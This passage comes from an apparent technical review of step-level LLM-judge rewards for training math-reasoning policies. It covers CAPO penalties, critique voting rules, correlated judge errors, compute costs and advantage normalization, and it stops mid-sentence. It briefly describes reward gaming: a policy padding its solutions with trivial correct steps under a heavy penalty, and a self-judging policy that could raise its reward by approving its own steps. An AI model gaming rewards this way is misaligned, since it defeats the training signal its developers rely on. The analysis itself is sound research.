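With a penalty of 2, a wrong step in a successful solution and a sound step in a failed one both get 0. D's false cancellation then scores the same as B's correct addition, and the researchers argue that such ties confuse the policy. A penalty of 1 breaks the tie, but in favor of the false cancellation. This is reasonable if right answers matter most, but less so if the goal is sound reasoning. The scores give little evidence about which setting is better, because the first three settings differ by less than a point and the run with equal weights did best on MATH500.

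The damage is clearer with the heaviest penalty, 5. Solutions grew longer and the average reward per token rose, while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to write many simple, correct steps. In solution B, one step in five gets −5, so the average reward per token is −1. Adding five trivial but correct steps would raise the average to −0.5 without bringing the policy any closer to the answer.

With the recommended weights, CAPO also produced longer solutions than GRPO. Xie and colleagues argue that the extra length was useful exploration rather than padding, because the average reward per token rose too. But that average also rose in the run with the heaviest penalty, so it doesn't show whether the extra length was useful. The improvement in accuracy with the recommended weights is better evidence.

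The researchers suggest that the penalty matters most late in training, when many samples reach the same answer and so the outcome reward no longer separates them. Early on, a weak policy can write many correct steps without solving the problem. SGPO, by contrast, used its judge only early in training. But SGPO graded only failed solutions, while CAPO can also distinguish between successful ones.

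### How much CAPO gained

The table shows average scores on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, with six benchmarks for the two smaller models and seven for the two larger ones. The last column uses the better of two rules for combining four critiques, which the next section explains.

| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, four critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
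| Llama-3 1B | 13.3 | 15.9 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3 3B | 24.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.7 | 34.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 |

The largest model scored 34.5 with GRPO and 37.0 with CAPO. However, GRPO did no better than the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it, so the baseline had learned almost nothing from reinforcement learning. The learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ may have been too low. *ScalePRM* used a rate fifty times higher for another 7B model, and GRPO with an answer key raised that model's average from 34.5 to 43.9. CAPO did improve the policy at the low rate, so the step penalties may speed up learning, but the experiment can't show whether they would still give an advantage over well-tuned GRPO.

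The averages also make the gain look broader than it is. The paper's averages don't quite match its individual scores, which average 37.4 for CAPO and 35.4 for GRPO. About half of this two-point difference comes from AIME24, where CAPO scored 10.8 and GRPO 3.6, a gap of about two problems out of 30. On the three general reasoning benchmarks, CAPO did no better than GRPO.

The Llama results are better evidence, because GRPO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on both models, and CAPO with four critiques beat GRPO by about two to three points. With one critique, CAPO beat GRPO by a point on the smaller Llama model and matched it on the larger one.

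Xie and colleagues also tested whether the gain came simply from adding a strong judge. In another set of GRPO runs, they had a judge assess the whole solution and added its verdict to the answer-key reward. These runs scored about the same as ordinary GRPO on all four models. The judge's verdict therefore seems to help only when it applies to particular steps.

The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at least ten times the size of the policies they assessed. The researchers describe this as a teacher guiding a student. Someone training a strong policy may not have a judge that is so much more capable, and the experiments don't show how CAPO works with a weaker judge.

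The judge can apparently do without the reference solution. In a separate comparison on the 7B model, the mathematics average was 33.1 with the reference and 32.4 without it, and the general reasoning average was 42.9 with it and 43.5 without. Both runs still used the answer key for the outcome reward. The researchers suggest that a reference can confuse the judge if the policy solves the problem differently. *ScalePRM* proposes that a judge with a reference may also approve flawed steps that lead to the right answer and reject sound steps in failed solutions. Even so, in that study, a judge trained on labels from a single check with a reference scored 66.4 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 63.9 for one trained on labels from a single check without a reference.

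### Whether the written critique is worth its cost

CAPO's prompt tells the judge to answer directly. In the paper's examples, the judge gives its verdict before explaining it, so the explanation can't have improved the verdict. Asking for the analysis first would let the judge check its work, but each solution would take longer to judge because the judge would have to write more text.

Three studies compare judges that write an analysis before the verdict with judges that don't. Xiong and colleagues trained both kinds by reinforcement learning on the same step labels. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a 7B model fine-tuned to analyze each step before answering yes or no with a model that gives only a score. Both models learned from human labels in PRM800K. *ScalePRM* compares two 14B judges that mark every step, only one of which explains each verdict first. The scores are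 from *ProcessBench* and comparable only within a row.

| Judge | With written analysis | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B | 60.5 | 47.9 |
| She and colleagues, 7B | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| *ScalePRM*, 14B | 65.7 | 67.5 |

In the first study, the critique added 12.6 points for the 7B judge but only 1.9 for the 1.5B judge. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's better reasoning, since a critique helps only if the judge can work through the step correctly. Part of the advantage in the *R-PRM* row comes from averaging ten analyses of each step. With a single analysis, even a version with further training scored 61.3, still 4.8 points above the score-only model.

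The training method may explain part of the disagreement with *ScalePRM*, whose judges learned by imitating written examples. When Xiong and colleagues trained their 1.5B judge by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, it scored 23.1 with critiques, while a judge trained by imitation to give only verdicts scored slightly higher, at 24.1. But She and colleagues' judge also learned by imitation and did benefit from critiques, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

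The ranking in *ScalePRM* reversed when the judges supplied the reward for training a 7B policy. The policy averaged 41.1 per cent on MATH500 and two AIME competitions when trained with the judge that explained its verdicts, and 34.0 with the judge that marked steps without explaining them. That was only half a point above the 33.5 it reached with a third judge, which gave a single verdict on the whole solution. Across all six benchmarks, averaged over sixteen attempts per problem, the policy scored about 45 with the explaining judge, 40 with the judge that only marked steps, and 41 when the answer key supplied the reward.

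These rewards came from the judge's final verdict on each solution, not from its verdicts on individual steps, so the experiment shows that explanations can improve an outcome reward but not whether they would improve step rewards such as CAPO's. The policy never reads the explanations and receives only a 0 or a 1, so it doesn't get the richer feedback that the paper credits them with giving. Any benefit must come from verdicts that are more accurate on the policy's own solutions or harder to exploit.

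Of these two judges, the one with the higher *ProcessBench* score would have been the worse choice for the reward. During training, the judge evaluates the policy's own solutions, which change in response to its verdicts. In this experiment it also had to assess the whole solution rather than find the first error, as *ProcessBench* requires. A 1.8-point lead on *ProcessBench* is too small to outweigh these differences in the task.

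Even a large difference in *ProcessBench* scores may matter little in use. Xiong and colleagues compared their 7B judge, which scored 60.5, with a conventional PRM that scored 35.7. When they used each judge to select solutions for fine-tuning a policy, the policy averaged 62.9 per cent across two sets of mathematics problems with the 7B judge and 61.9 with the PRM. When each judge instead guided the policy's search, rejecting bad steps so that the policy could try again, the averages were 63.3 and 61.3. *ProcessBench* is useful for ruling out judges that can't find errors, but a builder should compare the remaining candidates on recent solutions from the policy and, if possible, in short training runs.

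The more the judge has to write, the longer the analysis takes. She et al. estimate that their 7B judge would take about 23 seconds on eight H100 processors to assess a training batch of 1,024 solutions once. They based this on the time needed for *ProcessBench* solutions. Long reasoning or a 70B judge would take considerably longer.

### A policy that judges its own steps

A separate judge takes up memory and has to read every solution. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) instead have the policy write a short critique and a verdict of 1 or 0 after each of its own reasoning steps before continuing. The 1.5B reasoning model they used wrote 44 critique tokens for every 100 reasoning tokens on AIME24 problems.

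The policy first learned the format from examples. GPT-5 critiqued the steps of solutions sampled from the untrained model, and the researchers kept 5,056 solutions in which GPT-5's verdict on the final answer agreed with the answer key. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning with two main rewards. The first, for a correct final answer, applied to every token. The second, for a verdict on the final answer that matched the answer key, applied only to the critique tokens, so the policy couldn't increase the reward for its reasoning by approving its own steps.

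During reinforcement learning, nothing directly checks the verdicts on the earlier steps. Suppose the policy writes solution B, approves the false division in step 4 and then rejects the answer in step 5. The final verdict is right, so the critique gets the full reward, and the update can reinforce the mistaken approval of step 4. In solution D, the critique gets the reward for approving the right answer, even if it misses the invalid cancellation. The critiques have the same credit assignment problem as solutions trained with an outcome reward.

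In practice, training on the final verdict still improved the others. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the steps, since no human labels existed. After the initial fine-tuning, the policy recognized only 31 per cent of its wrong steps as wrong, and reinforcement learning without the critique reward left this almost unchanged. With the critique reward, it recognized 57 per cent, but the share of correct steps that it approved fell from 94 to 85 per cent. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rose from 46.4 to 67.4.

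On the same solutions, the best of seven external PRMs reached 65.9, even with its decision threshold tuned separately for each benchmark. The comparison favors the policy somewhat, because it judged its own very short steps, while most of the PRMs were designed for longer ones. The labels are also uncertain, since GPT-5-mini marked 19.2 per cent of the steps in AIME24 solutions as wrong and Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.1 per cent. However, the policy's overall score on that benchmark was nearly the same with either set of labels.

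The critiques don't seem to help the policy solve problems. Training raised its average accuracy from 41.2 to 48.4 per cent, but the trained policy scored 48.5 when told to leave the critiques out. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a policy trained without the critique reward, so the improvement may come entirely from the reward for right answers.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the policy's verdicts as step rewards for its reasoning. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.4 to 49.6 per cent, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6 to 67.1 per cent. They concluded that there was no robust gain. This version also removes the safeguard in the original design, because the policy can now get a higher reward by approving its own steps.

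## Combining several sampled critiques

A judge that samples its critiques can contradict itself. Solutions B and C begin with the same step, "20 + 28 = 48 are not red". Suppose 70 per cent of the judge's critiques accept this step and 30 per cent reject it on the grounds that adding up all the marbles would have been more direct. With one critique per solution, there is a 42 per cent chance that the judge accepts the step in one solution and rejects it in the other, so that the policy gets different rewards for the same text. Sampling several critiques and combining them makes such contradictions rarer, but it multiplies the compute needed for judging.

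### Where the variance comes from

Let $q$ be the probability of the verdict "correct" after a particular critique. If the judge samples a critique and then samples a verdict $V$, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", the variance of $V$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + \operatorname{Var}(q)$$

To see why, let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$ over critiques. The variance of a 0/1 verdict is $\bar q - \bar q^2$. Subtracting and adding the average of $q^2$ turns this into $(\bar q - \mathbb{E}[q^2]) + (\mathbb{E}[q^2] - \bar q^2)$, which are the two terms above. $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$ is the noise within critiques, which comes from sampling the verdict token after the critique is finished. $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ is the noise between critiques, which comes from their different conclusions about the same step.

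For the shared first step of B and C, suppose $q$ is 0.99 after the 70 per cent of critiques that accept it and 0.01 after the 30 per cent that reject it. The mean is 0.696, so the total variance is 0.696 × 0.304 = 0.212. Of this, about 0.010 (0.99 × 0.01) is noise within critiques and 0.202 (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.98²) is noise between critiques.

Reading the probability of the verdict token instead of sampling the token removes only the 0.010 of variance within critiques, so twenty critiques with their probabilities are about as precise as 21 sampled verdicts. If every critique ended with a probability of 0.7, all the variance would lie within critiques and reading the probability once would remove it, but written critiques seldom leave the verdict that open.

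Sampling more critiques is the only way to reduce the noise between them. Averaging $q$ over $K$ critiques divides the variance of this noise by $K$, so the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.45 with one critique to 0.22 with four and 0.16 with eight.

The average converges to 0.696, the judge's mean score for this step, but the step is sound, so the correct reward is 1. The mean squared error is (1 − 0.696)² + 0.202/$K$, or 0.294 with one critique, 0.118 with eight and 0.092 with infinitely many. With eight critiques, most of the error comes from the judge's bias against this step, which more sampling can't remove.

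### Four ways to combine the lists

CAPO's judge returns a list of wrong steps. When it writes $k$ critiques of a solution, Xie and colleagues combine the $k$ lists in one of four ways:

- intersection penalizes a step if all the critiques flag it as wrong;
- majority penalizes a step if at least half of them do;
- union penalizes a step if any of them does;
- average penalizes a step in proportion to the share of critiques that flag it.

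Suppose a critique flags a real error with probability 0.8 and a sound step with probability 0.15, and four critiques make mistakes independently. The last two columns apply the resulting error rates to the marble group, which has 4 wrong steps and 14 sound ones.

| Rule | Penalizes a real error | Penalizes a sound step | Real errors penalized, of 4 | Sound steps penalized, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
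| One critique | 0.80 | 0.15 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Intersection | 0.41 | 0.0005 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| At least three of four | 0.82 | 0.012 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Majority (at least two of four) | 0.97 | 0.11 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Union | 0.998 | 0.48 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Average (expected share of the penalty) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The union of the critiques catches nearly every error but penalizes more sound steps than wrong ones, because sound steps are more common. Their intersection almost never penalizes a sound step but misses more than half of the errors. Averaging the critiques gives the same expected penalties as a single critique, but the penalties vary half as much.

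With an even number of critiques, the rule for ties matters. Xie and colleagues count two flags out of four as a majority. Requiring three would miss more errors but penalize about a ninth as many sound steps. It would still miss fewer errors and penalize fewer sound steps than a single critique.

The results of intersection and union also change with the number of critiques. With eight independent critiques, intersection would catch only 17 per cent of real errors, and union would penalize 73 per cent of sound steps. A builder who adds critiques should therefore readjust the threshold.

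### Why extra critiques add less than they seem to

These error rates are calculated with one fixed chance of a flag for every real error and another for every sound step. In practice, the 0.8 is an average over easy and hard cases. A judge finds some errors almost every time and misses others almost every time, because every critique comes from the same model reading the same text.

Suppose the judge flags three quarters of the real errors every time and the rest only one time in five. Suppose it also flags a tenth of the sound steps 90 per cent of the time and the others one time in fifteen. The average flag rates are still 0.8 for real errors and 0.15 for sound steps, but the voting rules now behave differently.

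| Rule | Real error, independent | Real error, shared mistakes | Sound step, independent | Sound step, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| At least three of four | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Majority | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Union | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Majority voting now catches no more errors than a single critique, and it penalizes only slightly fewer sound steps. The choice of combining rule also matters less because the critiques mostly repeat one another.

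Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The same formula applies to $n$ critiques from one judge. In the example with shared mistakes, two critiques both miss a real error 16 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if they were independent. The correlation is (0.16 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.75, so four critiques count as about 1.2 independent ones. A builder can measure $\rho$ this way by having the judge critique each step in a labeled set twice.

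Hossain and colleagues studied panels of different judges, but one of their comparisons resembles sampling a single judge repeatedly. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 when choosing the better of two answers. At a correlation of 0.375, four critiques would count as 1.9 independent ones, eight would count as 2.2, and no number of critiques would count as more than 2.7. The researchers caution that this effective number describes variance and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

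Adding judges from other developers doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the same study, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected from independent judges. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even when Kohli tuned them on the correct answers.

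Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers that differ from the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) considers this explanation for a similar result, in which three language models repeated another model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, where 121 were expected. Whether a division is correct is less open to interpretation, so errors on mathematical steps may be less correlated.

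Sampling more verdicts doesn't correct a judge's bias either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested AI judges on 23 pairs of AI systems for which human votes had settled on a winner. At every sample size tested, GPT-6 Luna failed to reach the human result on 16 of the pairs. A majority vote of five judges failed on 3, and Claude Haiku 4.5 alone failed on 1.

### Voting in CAPO

Xie and colleagues trained policies with penalties from four sampled critiques and from one greedy critique, generated by always taking the judge's most likely token. They tried union and average on only two of the policies. The scores are averages over the benchmarks described earlier.

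| Policy | One greedy critique | Intersection | Majority | Union | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 16.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3 3B | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1 | 32.3 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 36.8 | 36.7 |

Voting with the better rule improved three of the policies by one to two points. For the 7B model, the best of the four rules beat a single critique by only 0.2 points. The reported standard deviations are 0.1 to 0.4 for most of these averages, but the deviations seem to come from repeated evaluations, so results from a second training run could differ by more.

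The largest gain, for Llama-3 1B, is also hard to interpret. About half of it comes from ARC-c, a multiple-choice science test, where the score rose from 28.5 to 34.0. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. On mathematics alone, the average rose from 13.9 to 15.7.

Under the researchers' definition of intersection, all critiques must agree before a step gets a penalty, so intersection is the most lenient rule for the policy and union the harshest. The researchers instead describe intersection as strict, saying that all critiques must agree before a step earns a positive reward, and they suggest that small policies need a strict rule and larger ones a lenient rule. The results do suggest that avoiding false penalties helped the two smallest policies, but they don't establish a general rule about size, since majority did better on the 3B model and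 the differences at 7B are small.

In a separate test with the 1.5B policy and intersection, the average score on the general reasoning benchmarks was 33.2 with two critiques, 34.1 with four and 35.0 with eight. If the critiques were independent, going from two to eight would have cut the share of real errors penalized from 64 to 17 per cent. Scores still rose, perhaps because the critiques largely repeated one another or because false penalties do more harm than missed errors. Most of the rise came from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy increased from 17.5 to 22.1 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. GRPO with a verdict on the whole solution improved almost as much, from 32.1 with two samples to 33.6 with eight, so the benefit of more samples isn't specific to step penalties.

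### How much voting improves the judge

*ProcessBench* directly measures how combining critiques affects the judge. Xiong and colleagues took the majority of eight verdicts on each step. Zhao and colleagues used a judge, GenPRM, that can also write and run code to check a step. They averaged its probability of "Yes" over eight critiques and accepted the step if the average was at least 0.5.

| Judge | One critique | Eight critiques | Gain |
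|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B, absolute labels | 53.8 | 55.8 | 2.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B, relative-effective labels | 61.9 | 64.1 | 2.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B, ratio labels | 60.5 | 61.8 | 1.3 |
| GenPRM 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 | 6.1 |
| GenPRM 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 | 5.3 |
| GenPRM 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 | 5.0 |

Xiong and colleagues attribute their modest gains to the binary verdict. In a vote over numerical answers, wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones match. With only two possible verdicts, all the wrong votes fall on the same one. But GenPRM's verdicts are binary too, so this can't explain why GenPRM gained more than twice as much.

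The way the judges were trained may explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and early in their experiments the judge's output quickly became less varied, until its four critiques of a step often ended in the same verdict. They changed the training to limit this. GenPRM was trained to imitate written examples, which may have left more random variation for voting to remove. No experiment tests this explanation, but a builder can check how often repeated critiques disagree before deciding to use eight of them.

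GenPRM gained more on hard problems than on easy ones. The 7B judge improved by 2.3 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and by 7.0 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. The 1.5B judge fell from 52.8 to 51.3 on GSM8K.

A larger judge can be a better use of computation than voting over several critiques from a smaller one, and voting is worthwhile only if the judge is already reasonably good. Eight critiques from the 1.5B judge take 1.7 times as much computation as one from the 7B judge and score 12 points lower. Eight from the 7B judge take 1.75 times as much as one from the 32B judge and score 3 points higher. The computation ratios assume that critiques are equally long and that computation per token is proportional to model size.

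Averaging probabilities and counting verdicts can give different results. If three critiques end with probabilities of 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45 that a step is correct, two of the three verdicts are "incorrect", but the average is 0.63. The builder can use the average as the reward without applying a threshold.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

When critiques disagree about a step, the judge is more likely to be wrong about it. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement predicts mistakes. Their judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 mathematics model, gave a main verdict on each of 1,152 human-labeled steps and then wrote ten more critiques at a higher temperature. The researchers averaged the verdict probabilities over these ten and computed the entropy of the result:

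$$H(\bar q) = -\bar q\log_2 \bar q-(1-\bar q)\log_2(1-\bar q)$$

The entropy is 0 when every critique gives the same verdict with probability 1, and 1 bit when they are evenly split. Like the variance, it separates into a part within critiques and a part between them. For the first step of B and C, the total is 0.89 bits, of which 0.81 is between critiques.

The entropy predicted which main verdicts were right with an AUROC of 0.68. The between-critique part of the entropy identified the judge's mistakes almost as well as the total. Replacing the probabilities with counts of verdicts made the predictions worse, so the probabilities are worth reading even though using them removes little variance.

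An AUROC of 0.68 is useful but far from reliable. The judge was also weak. It was right on 77 per cent of the steps, while always answering "no error" would have been right on 89 per cent, because only 11 per cent contained errors. The result may not carry over to better judges.

The researchers leave the use of this signal in reinforcement learning to future work. One option is to give no step reward when the entropy is high. CAPO's average rule does something similar, since a step that half of the critiques flag gets half of the penalty. However, low entropy doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, because all the critiques can share the same error.

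### Filtering out bad critiques

Voting gives a careless critique the same weight as a careful one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a second model to remove the careless ones. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own criteria for a general question, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers add up the scores from several samples, so eight samples produce totals from 8 to 80, which tie less often than single scores do. The second model, which they call a meta reward model, estimates whether each critique's scores are right, and only the half it rates highest count toward the total.

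| Samples | All critiques | Better half only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

These scores are averages over several benchmarks, most of which test picking the best answer. Filtering eight critiques helped more than raising their number to 32. Using only the critique that the filter rated highest out of 32 gave a score of 71.5, which was better than summing all 32.

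The gain from voting is smaller when measured against a single greedy critique, which scored 69.9. Eight sampled critiques without the filter improved on that by only 0.7 points. Part of the gain from voting therefore makes up for the randomness that sampling introduced.

Two comparison judges in the study illustrate the variance formula. CLoud writes a critique and then computes a score with a separate output layer. Sampling eight critiques improved CLoud by only 0.3 points, because its score hardly changed from one critique to the next. For an ordinary prompted judge, eight votes added 0.6 points, and weighting the votes by token probability raised the gain to 1.1.

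The filter was trained on whether a critique's scores picked the right answer, which doesn't show that the critique's reasoning was valid. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that generative reward models often reach the right verdict through an invalid critique, although a wrong verdict almost always comes with a flawed critique. Voting doesn't check the reasoning either. Four critiques that reject step 4 of B for four different reasons, three of them mistaken, count as much as four that all point out that 64 divided by 16 is 4.

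*EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this when training the judge. It derives evaluation criteria from human-written critiques, and a separate model uses them to reward the content of the judge's critiques as well as the verdict. This model is used only in training, so it adds no computation when the judge scores solutions. The paper reports improvements on seven benchmarks and in policies trained with the judge. Like DeepSeek-GRM, it evaluates general answers rather than steps of a proof or calculation.

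### Voting once to make training labels

A builder can also use voting to train the judge and then ask it for only one critique per solution. *ScalePRM* had a 32B model check each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. It then picked one critique per solution that agreed with the majority on every step, and trained a 14B judge on the selected critiques.

On *ProcessBench*, the judge that only marks steps scored 67.5 after training on these examples, compared with 63.9 after training on single checks. The judge that explains its verdicts improved from 59.8 to 65.7. Taking the majority verdict on each whole solution, instead of on each step, gave slightly lower scores of 66.6 and 65.0. The same model did the checking throughout, so the gains came from repeating the checks.

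The researchers also labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89 per cent of steps and single checks matched on 76 per cent, so voting removed about half of the disagreements. If every check had an independent 76 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 16 would be right nearly 99 per cent of the time. The lower observed agreement suggests that the model made many of its errors repeatedly.

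### What the critiques cost

The table shows how many tokens the judge writes for a training batch of 192 solutions, with 16 for each of 12 problems. The batch contains about 147,000 tokens and 1,306 steps if its solutions are as long as those from the 7B policy in the study by Xiong and colleagues, which averaged 768 tokens and 6.8 steps. The lengths of 500 and 300 tokens are assumptions, while 2,048 is the limit Xie and colleagues set for their judge and 3,096 is the limit Xiong and colleagues set for theirs.

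| What the judge critiques | Tokens per critique | One critique | Eight critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 500 | 96,000 | 768,000 |
| Whole solution | 2,048 | 393,000 | 3.1 million |
| Each step separately | 300 | 392,000 | 3.1 million |
| Each step separately | 3,096 | 4.0 million | 32.3 million |

Eight critiques of 500 tokens each contain five times as much text as the policy's solution. If the judge has 72 billion parameters and the policy has 7 billion, writing the critiques takes over 50 times as much computation as writing the solution. The judge also has to read the solution, but it can do this once and reuse the result for all eight critiques.

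Sampling two critiques first, and six more only when those two disagree, would take less compute. The first step of B and C would need 4.5 critiques on average, and steps on which the judge's critiques nearly always agree would need little more than two. However, both initial critiques wrongly reject this first step 9 per cent of the time, and no more critiques are then sampled to correct the error.

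The builder could also spend the computation on more solutions. Suppose the true rewards vary between solutions with variance $\tau^2$, and each critique adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average reward over $N$ solutions with $K$ critiques each then has variance $(\tau^2+\sigma^2/K)/N$. If a solution costs $c_s$ to write and train on, and a critique costs $c_j$, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at

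$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_j}}$$

When the two variances are equal, four critiques are best only if a solution takes 16 times as much compute as a critique. When the judge is much larger than the policy, one critique is usually best. This is a rough guide because it assumes the builder averages the critiques and can easily get more problems or solutions.

Voting on training labels avoids most of this computation during reinforcement learning. *ScalePRM* checks each of 64,000 solutions 16 times, for a total of about a million critiques. Sampling eight critiques per solution instead of one during reinforcement learning would add as many critiques in about 760 batches of 192 solutions. For longer runs, or several runs with the same judge, voting once on the labels takes less computation, as long as the judge stays accurate on the policy's new solutions.

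## Turning step rewards into advantages

Suppose a judge has correctly marked all 18 marble steps, 14 as sound and 4 as wrong. The builder still has to turn these verdicts into advantages, and published methods do this so differently that the false cancellation in D can get an advantage anywhere from +1 to −1.34.

### Which errors normalization cancels

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If a judge's score $s_i$ differs from the correct reward $r_i$ only by a scale $a > 0$ and a shift $b$, so that $s_i = a r_i + b$, both disappear:

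$$\frac{s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}=\frac{a\,r_i+b-a\operatorname{mean}(r)-b}{a\operatorname{std}(r)}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so it keeps the scale. The next table uses the share of sound steps as the reward and adds four kinds of error.

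| Judge's scores | A | B | C | D | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +1.49, +0.09, −1.31, −0.26 |
| All 0.1 too low | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | the same |
| All halved | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.375 | the same |
| 0.1 extra for five-step solutions | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +1.36, +0.52, −1.15, −0.73 |
| Misses the error in D | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.90, −0.30, −1.51, +0.90 |

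A judge can therefore be too harsh on hard problems without doing harm, as long as it is equally harsh on every solution to the same problem. A preference for longer solutions still has an effect because it changes the gaps between scores. Missing one error does more harm because it changes the order of the scores. D goes from a penalty to a reward, and B, which the judge scored correctly, goes from slightly positive to negative.

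If a group contains only two distinct rewards, any distortion that keeps their order is harmless, because a straight line can always map two values onto two others. With three or more distinct rewards, the distortion has to be linear to be harmless.

The scale of the judge's score matters again when the builder adds the score to an outcome reward, because it determines the relative weight of the two rewards. The exception is a group in which every solution has the same outcome. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that the shared outcome reward then cancels, leaving only the differences in process reward. Normalizing the two rewards separately before adding them, as *PAPO* (2026) does, also makes the judge's scale irrelevant.

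### The marble group under ten schemes

The table applies ten schemes to the same verdicts. The judge's verdict on a whole solution is assumed to match whether the final answer is correct, so the judge accepts D as a whole despite marking its third step wrong. A single number applies to every step of a solution. Multiple numbers are listed in step order, with those for wrong steps in bold.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D |
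|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward or overall verdict | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| SGPO's grade | +0.78 | +0.09 | −1.66 | +0.78 |
| Verdict plus share of sound steps | +1.14 | −0.87 | −1.11 | +0.84 |
| PAPO | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| CAPO | +1.15, +1.15, +1.15, +1.15 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, **−1.44**, −0.58 | −0.58, **−1.44**, −0.58, **−1.44**, −0.58 | +1.15, +1.15, **+0.29**, +1.15 |
| Selective | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0, 0, 0, **−1**, 0 | 0, **−1**, 0, **−1**, 0 | +1, +1, **0**, +1 |
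| Normalize, then sum | +2.14, +1.60, +1.07, +0.53 | +0.27, −0.27, −0.80, **−1.34**, +0.53 | −2.14, **−2.67**, −0.80, **−1.34**, +0.53 | −0.27, −0.80, **−1.34**, +0.53 |
| Global step-reward | +1.33, +1.20, +1.07, +0.93 | −0.84, −0.92, −1.00, **−1.08**, −0.72 | −1.28, **−1.36**, −1.00, **−1.08**, −0.72 | +0.79, +0.65, **+0.52**, +0.93 |
| Sum, then normalize | +1.90, +0.92, −0.05, −1.03 | +1.90, +0.92, −0.05, **−1.03**, −1.03 | +0.92, **−0.05**, −0.05, **−1.03**, −1.03 | +0.92, −0.05, **−1.03**, −1.03 |
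| Minimum (before the baseline) | +1, +0.75, +0.50, +0.25 | −1, −1, −1, **−1**, 0 | −1, **−1**, −0.50, **−0.50**, 0 | −1, −1, **−1**, 0 |

### One reward for the whole solution

The simplest scheme condenses the verdicts into one number per solution and puts it into the usual GRPO formula. Chen and colleagues do this with SGPO's grade, but only in groups where every solution is wrong. The marble group shows why this restriction is sensible. B scores 0.73 for getting as far as step 4, just above the group's mean of 0.69, so it gets a small positive advantage and training makes its false division slightly more likely. C gets nearly all the negative advantage.

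One of four schemes in *ScalePRM* avoids this by giving the overall verdict more weight than the steps. If the judge marks $k$ of $n$ steps as correct and its overall verdict is $y$ (1 or 0), the reward is

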